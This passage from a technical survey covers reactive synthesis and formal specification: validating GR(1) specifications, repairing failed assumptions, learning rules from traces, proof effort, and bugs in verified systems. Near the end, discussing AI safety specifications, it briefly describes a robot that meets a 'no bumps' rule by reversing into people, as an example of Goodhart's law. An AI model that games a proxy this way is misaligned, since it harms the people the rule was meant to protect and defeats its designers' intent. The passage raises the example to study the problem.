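The environment's winning strategy, or counterstrategy, shows this directly by alternating between two states, one with fog and one with roadworks. Larger counterstrategies are much harder to read. One team got a counterstrategy with more than 200 states and preferred to change its approach rather than study it. In *Developing a Practical Reactive Synthesis Tool* (2016), Ryzhyk and Walker describe a visual debugger in which the user explores the counterstrategy to trace the failure to a defect in the specification. Ma’ayan and Maoz suggest that a single path to failure, though incomplete, may help engineers more than the whole counterstrategy.

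A broken assumption was harder to notice than an unrealizable specification. One team had a realizable specification, ran the controller, and found that it met none of its guarantees. Another team wrote assumptions where it needed guarantees. In Spectra the two differ by one keyword, asm or gar, and no analysis reported the mistake because it affected neither realizability nor well-separation. Spectra can show how a system could force its environment to violate the assumptions, but one such strategy had more than 150 states.

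A vacuity check looks for rules that have no effect. For □(load → ◇deliver), a model checker can test whether the finished controller satisfies the stronger rule □¬load. If it does, the robot never loads anything, so the original rule has no effect. This takes an extra check for each part of each rule, and a person has to judge the results, because some rules are meant for events that should never happen.

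### Simulating a system that is correct by construction

All the students reported finding bugs in realizable, well-separated specifications they had believed correct. They found most of these bugs by running the controller. Spectra has a tool for stepping through a controller's behaviour, but it became hard to use with many variables, so every team also wrote a simulated environment in Java. The simulation has to be written carefully so that it obeys the specification's assumptions. If it doesn't, Spectra prints a warning and the guarantees may fail from then on.

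Most teams chose the environment's behaviour at random, which can easily miss rare cases. If a fault appears in one run out of a thousand, a hundred runs will miss it about 90% of the time. One team believed for a while that its controller worked because the problem occurred only once in many runs. Other teams made rare events more frequent or scripted specific scenarios. This is ordinary testing, applied to the specification rather than the code.

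Spectra's higher-level constructs, such as counters and ready-made patterns, shortened specifications, and students found the language simple overall. But they often didn't understand the patterns. One team asked whether "P becomes true after Q" means for one step or forever, and whether it starts at the current step or the next. The constructs also add hidden variables. The median vacuum cleaner specification had about 24. If each has two values, they can multiply the number of states by up to 17 million. Students couldn't predict which changes would slow the tool down.

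The students did see advantages. One team estimated that 20 to 30 lines of Spectra could replace hundreds of lines of ordinary code. Another thought synthesis suited the junction task best, because almost every guarantee there depended on the environment. That team thought ordinary programming would have been much easier for the other tasks.

The study is good evidence about what goes wrong, since Ma’ayan and Maoz compared the students' comments with the specifications themselves. It is weaker evidence about whether synthesis is worth the trouble, because the students were beginners at one university using one tool, and no second group wrote the same controllers by hand. However, Ryzhyk and Walker, who were experts, reached similar conclusions. Ma’ayan and Maoz report that the pair found that synthesis doesn't replace human expertise and that designers should build specifications in small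 steps.

### When an assumption fails in operation

A designer can validate a specification carefully and still be wrong about the environment. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, use the arbiter with the access signal a as an example. Their specification assumes □a, meaning that the resource is always open. If somebody locks it even once, the proof no longer guarantees the arbiter's behaviour, including mutual exclusion. The controller may have no response defined for that case, because a GR(1) strategy only has to define moves for legal inputs.

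One solution is to weaken the specification so that it fits what happened, and then synthesize a new controller. Georgescu and colleagues report that an earlier method did this by dropping both □a and the guarantee that forbids grants while a is off. The new specification is realizable, but the arbiter can ignore the lock. They prefer repairs that keep all the guarantees, and give two examples:

- □◇a, which means that the resource always opens again eventually;
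- □((G1 ∨ G2) → a), which means that nobody locks the resource while a client has it.

The assumption □((G1 ∨ G2) → a) is logically equivalent to the guarantee □(¬a → (¬G1 ∧ ¬G2)), so the specification now assumes what the arbiter was supposed to ensure. If the environment sets a before the arbiter chooses its grants, as in the games described earlier, it can keep a off forever. The arbiter can then serve its clients only by granting a locked resource, which breaks both the assumption and the guarantee. This repair makes sense if the arbiter chooses first and the lock has to wait until the bus is free. The assumption □◇a avoids the problem because only the environment controls a.

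Georgescu and colleagues' algorithm learns weaker assumptions from the recorded violation and, where necessary, weakens guarantees until the specification is realizable again. It searches for several repairs and ranks them, partly by how well they would tolerate further unexpected behavior. In five case studies, it found repairs that preserved every original guarantee.

However, observation cannot refute some assumptions. A finite recording can contradict □a but never □◇a, because the resource could still open after the recording ends. If somebody locks the resource for good, the arbiter waits forever with no evidence that its assumption is false. Adaptation, like a monitor that compares a world model with reality, also reacts only after an assumption has failed, which may be too late.

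Georgescu and colleagues warn that designers may choose assumptions because they make a specification realizable rather than because they are true. The students at the junction did this. Their assumption that fog clears is reasonable, but the tool would also have accepted an unreasonable one.

### Learning rules from recorded behaviour

Engineers can avoid writing rules themselves by collecting recordings of good and bad behaviour and having a program find rules that separate them. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for this called GR1MINE. It looks for assumptions and guarantees such that every good recording that satisfies the assumptions also satisfies the guarantees, and every bad recording satisfies the assumptions but breaks at least one guarantee. GR1MINE turns these conditions into a SAT problem and allows longer rules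 only when shorter ones fail.

Kouteili and colleagues compared it with ATLAS, an existing learner, on 120 specifications. They generated 20 good and 20 bad recordings from each and allowed three minutes per problem. The table gives the number of problems for which each tool found a formula:

| Source of the recordings | Problems | GR1MINE | ATLAS, any LTL formula | ATLAS, restricted to GR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
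| GR(1) specifications | 60 | 60 | 33 | 22 |
| Other specifications from the synthesis competition | 60 | 38 | 18 | 1 |

Of the 18 formulas that ATLAS found for the competition problems without the restriction, half were unrealizable and the rest were trivial, meaning that a controller with one state could satisfy them. A general learner doesn't distinguish assumptions from guarantees, so a synthesis tool has to find a controller that satisfies the formula for every possible sequence of inputs.

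These results show that GR1MINE finds usable formulas quickly, but they don't show that the formulas match what the designer meant. A formula counts as a solution if it separates the good recordings from the bad in a set of 40, each six steps long. If none of the bad recordings of an arbiter contains a double grant, the shortest formula need not forbid one. Somebody also has to sort the recordings into good and bad, which may be easier than writing temporal logic but requires the same knowledge of what the system should do.

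### How proof effort grows

The best measurements of how specifications affect effort come from post hoc verification. In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) analysed 15,018 lemmas, with about 215,000 lines of proof, from the verified kernel seL4 and two other large projects. They found that the length of a lemma's proof grows with the square of the number of different definitions in its statement, so a statement with twice as many definitions needs a proof about four times as long.

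Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014), in *Productivity for proof engineering*, found that effort in person-weeks grows in proportion to the length of the proof. Drawing partly on this result, Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) conclude in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verification effort seems to grow with the square of the specification's size. microkerneldude's *benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) repeats the quadratic rule and argues that simple ratios of proof to code are therefore a poor way to compare projects.

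In most of the projects, the rule fits much less well unless researchers first leave out definitions that appear in the statement but not in the proof. The rate of growth also differs widely between projects. Klein and colleagues cite a later study of a public archive of proofs, in which the rule fitted only about 50 of 200 entries well, although software verification was especially common among the entries that fitted best.

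If the quadratic rule holds, a specification of size n needs a proof whose size is proportional to n². If engineers can split the specification into k independent parts of equal size, the total proof size is proportional to k(n/k)², or n²/k, which reduces the proof effort. This is another argument for contracts, although engineers must also prove that the parts work together.

None of this applies directly to automatic synthesis, where nobody writes a proof. It could apply to derivation by proved steps, because people still do much of the proving there. Klein and colleagues also found that specification length grew in proportion to code length across the functions of seL4, which matters more for synthesis. If this is also true of temporal logic, a synthesis user will need more rules for a larger system, even if there are far fewer rules than lines of code.

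Klein and colleagues suggest gaining confidence in a large specification by proving short, standard properties about it. For seL4, one such property is that nobody can change data without permission. A synthesis user can likewise check that the written rules imply a short property that isn't already among them.

### Where verified systems still had bugs

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, searched for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep data consistent across several servers. They spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the verified protocols and found none, although mature unverified systems have many such bugs. They did find 16 bugs elsewhere:

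| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the verified part to networks and disks | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specification | 2 |

Many of the bugs came from false assumptions. For example, Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers used a protocol that can lose and duplicate messages, so an old update that arrived twice could overwrite a newer one. Synthesized controllers have the same weakness, because they depend on assumptions about their inputs and on handwritten code that reads sensors and drives motors.

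One of the two specification bugs was a vacuous rule. A test program for Chapar should have checked that anyone who can see a post about a new photo can also see the photo. Instead, it checked for the post again in a branch that runs only if the post is there, so the rule had the form p → p and could never fail.

The other bug was that IronFleet's specification didn't require the server to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers it twice. Most applications expect this behavior, and IronFleet's server provided it. But when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to turn it off, the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness doesn't include this property.

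Fonseca and colleagues turned this experiment into a method called negative testing. A tool damages the program at random and reports any damaged version that still passes verification, because the specification may be missing a rule. To find a version that no longer removed duplicates, the tool needed an average of 18 or 377 or 8,015 attempts, depending on the function.

Negative testing works because the programmer's code contains some knowledge that the specification lacks. A synthesized program contains no such knowledge, so introducing faults into it can only show which of its behaviours the specification doesn't require. A designer might still notice that the specification allows the arbiter to make pointless grants, but couldn't discover a missing function this way, because the tool never built it.

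The exact proportions mean little because the sample is only 16 bugs from three research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed bugs in other components that the proofs rely on.

### Safety as a specification

A forklift's rules can be incomplete, but at least each one refers to something a sensor can measure. A general AI system may need a specification for "don't cause harm". Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible safety specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked:

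| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | People judge the system's safety by intuition |
| 2 | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI system |
| 3 | Handwritten formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Logical rules in which neural networks recognize some of the concepts |
| 5 | Formal rules built from parts that an AI system writes and people audit |
| 6 | Handwritten formal rules for comprehensive safety |
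| 7 | A complete description of everything people might want, in every context |

The forklift's specification is at Level 3. Dalrymple and colleagues regard such specifications as routine in controller design, but expect much more difficulty with open-ended systems. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost any fact about the world, so the rule needs a very detailed world model. A rule against advice the chatbot believes is harmful would instead require a reliable way to read its beliefs. Even with such a method, people would still disagree about what counts as harm.

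Designers often use a proxy, something measurable that usually accompanies harm. For the hospital robot, the rule could be □¬bump, where bump is a signal from a front sensor. Few bumps mean few injuries in normal driving, but a robot that reverses into people also satisfies the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people or machines optimize for it. They conclude that a specification may have to be highly accurate if the system is good at planning. Synthesis is an extreme case because the solver searches all possible strategies.

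Dalrymple and colleagues try to reduce this pressure by requiring specifications that a system can satisfy completely. A planner that has met such a specification gains nothing by pushing the measure further. This helps with goals such as "as few bumps as possible", but not with □¬bump, which the reversing robot already satisfies completely.

Developers could also learn the specification from human behaviour. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit several different goals, and that people usually can't read the learned result. GR1MINE produces formulas short enough to read, but many formulas can fit its recordings too.

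Their main reply to these difficulties is that better AI will make specifications easier to write. AI systems could suggest rules, criticize proposed ones, and find cases in which two candidate specifications differ. For example, the three-rule and seven-rule specifications of the arbiter differ on a run in which client 1 gets the bus without asking for it. A designer can judge that run without reading any temporal logic. This would probably help a great deal with faults that people can recognize on sight. Comparing two candidates can't reveal a rule that both lack, so much depends on how good the AI system is at proposing new rules. An AI system can also misread what people want, as the translations from English in *Natural Synthesis* showed.

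Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of the goal, at least for training. That is a fair answer to critics who prefer another approach, but it doesn't make the statement easier to write.

### What synthesis adds to the work

Post hoc verification also needs a specification, which can go wrong in many of the same ways. The developers of seL4 warn that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". Fonseca and colleagues found a vacuous rule, a missing rule and false assumptions in verified systems that had not been synthesized. Engineers also have to resolve ambiguous requirements with either method, as Bloem and colleagues argued in the case of ARM's bus.

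Synthesis takes extra work mainly because the designer has to think of and write down requirements that a competent programmer would have met anyway. The rule missing from IronFleet's specification did no harm because a programmer supplied the missing function. Nothing in that specification would have made a synthesis tool include the function, just as nothing in the forklift's specification made the tool protect the lifting mechanism.

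Ma'ayan and Maoz explain that engineers can write and examine properties one at a time for verification, but must consider all of them together for synthesis. An engineer verifying a finished junction controller only has to check that one controller under its assumptions, and can stop after proving that two conflicting lights are never green at once. A synthesis tool may return any controller that satisfies the formulas, so from that rule alone it may produce lights that are always red. Requiring that every car gets through then means adding assumptions about fog and roadworks. These must be strong enough to make the specification realizable, and the controller must not be able to violate them.

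The extra work of writing a specification complete enough for synthesis depends on how much the engineers would otherwise have verified. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification describes "and nothing more", so that specification already had to cover the kernel's whole behaviour. Synthesis would add few rules to a specification like that, but a team that only wants to rule out crashes would have to write almost the whole specification anew.
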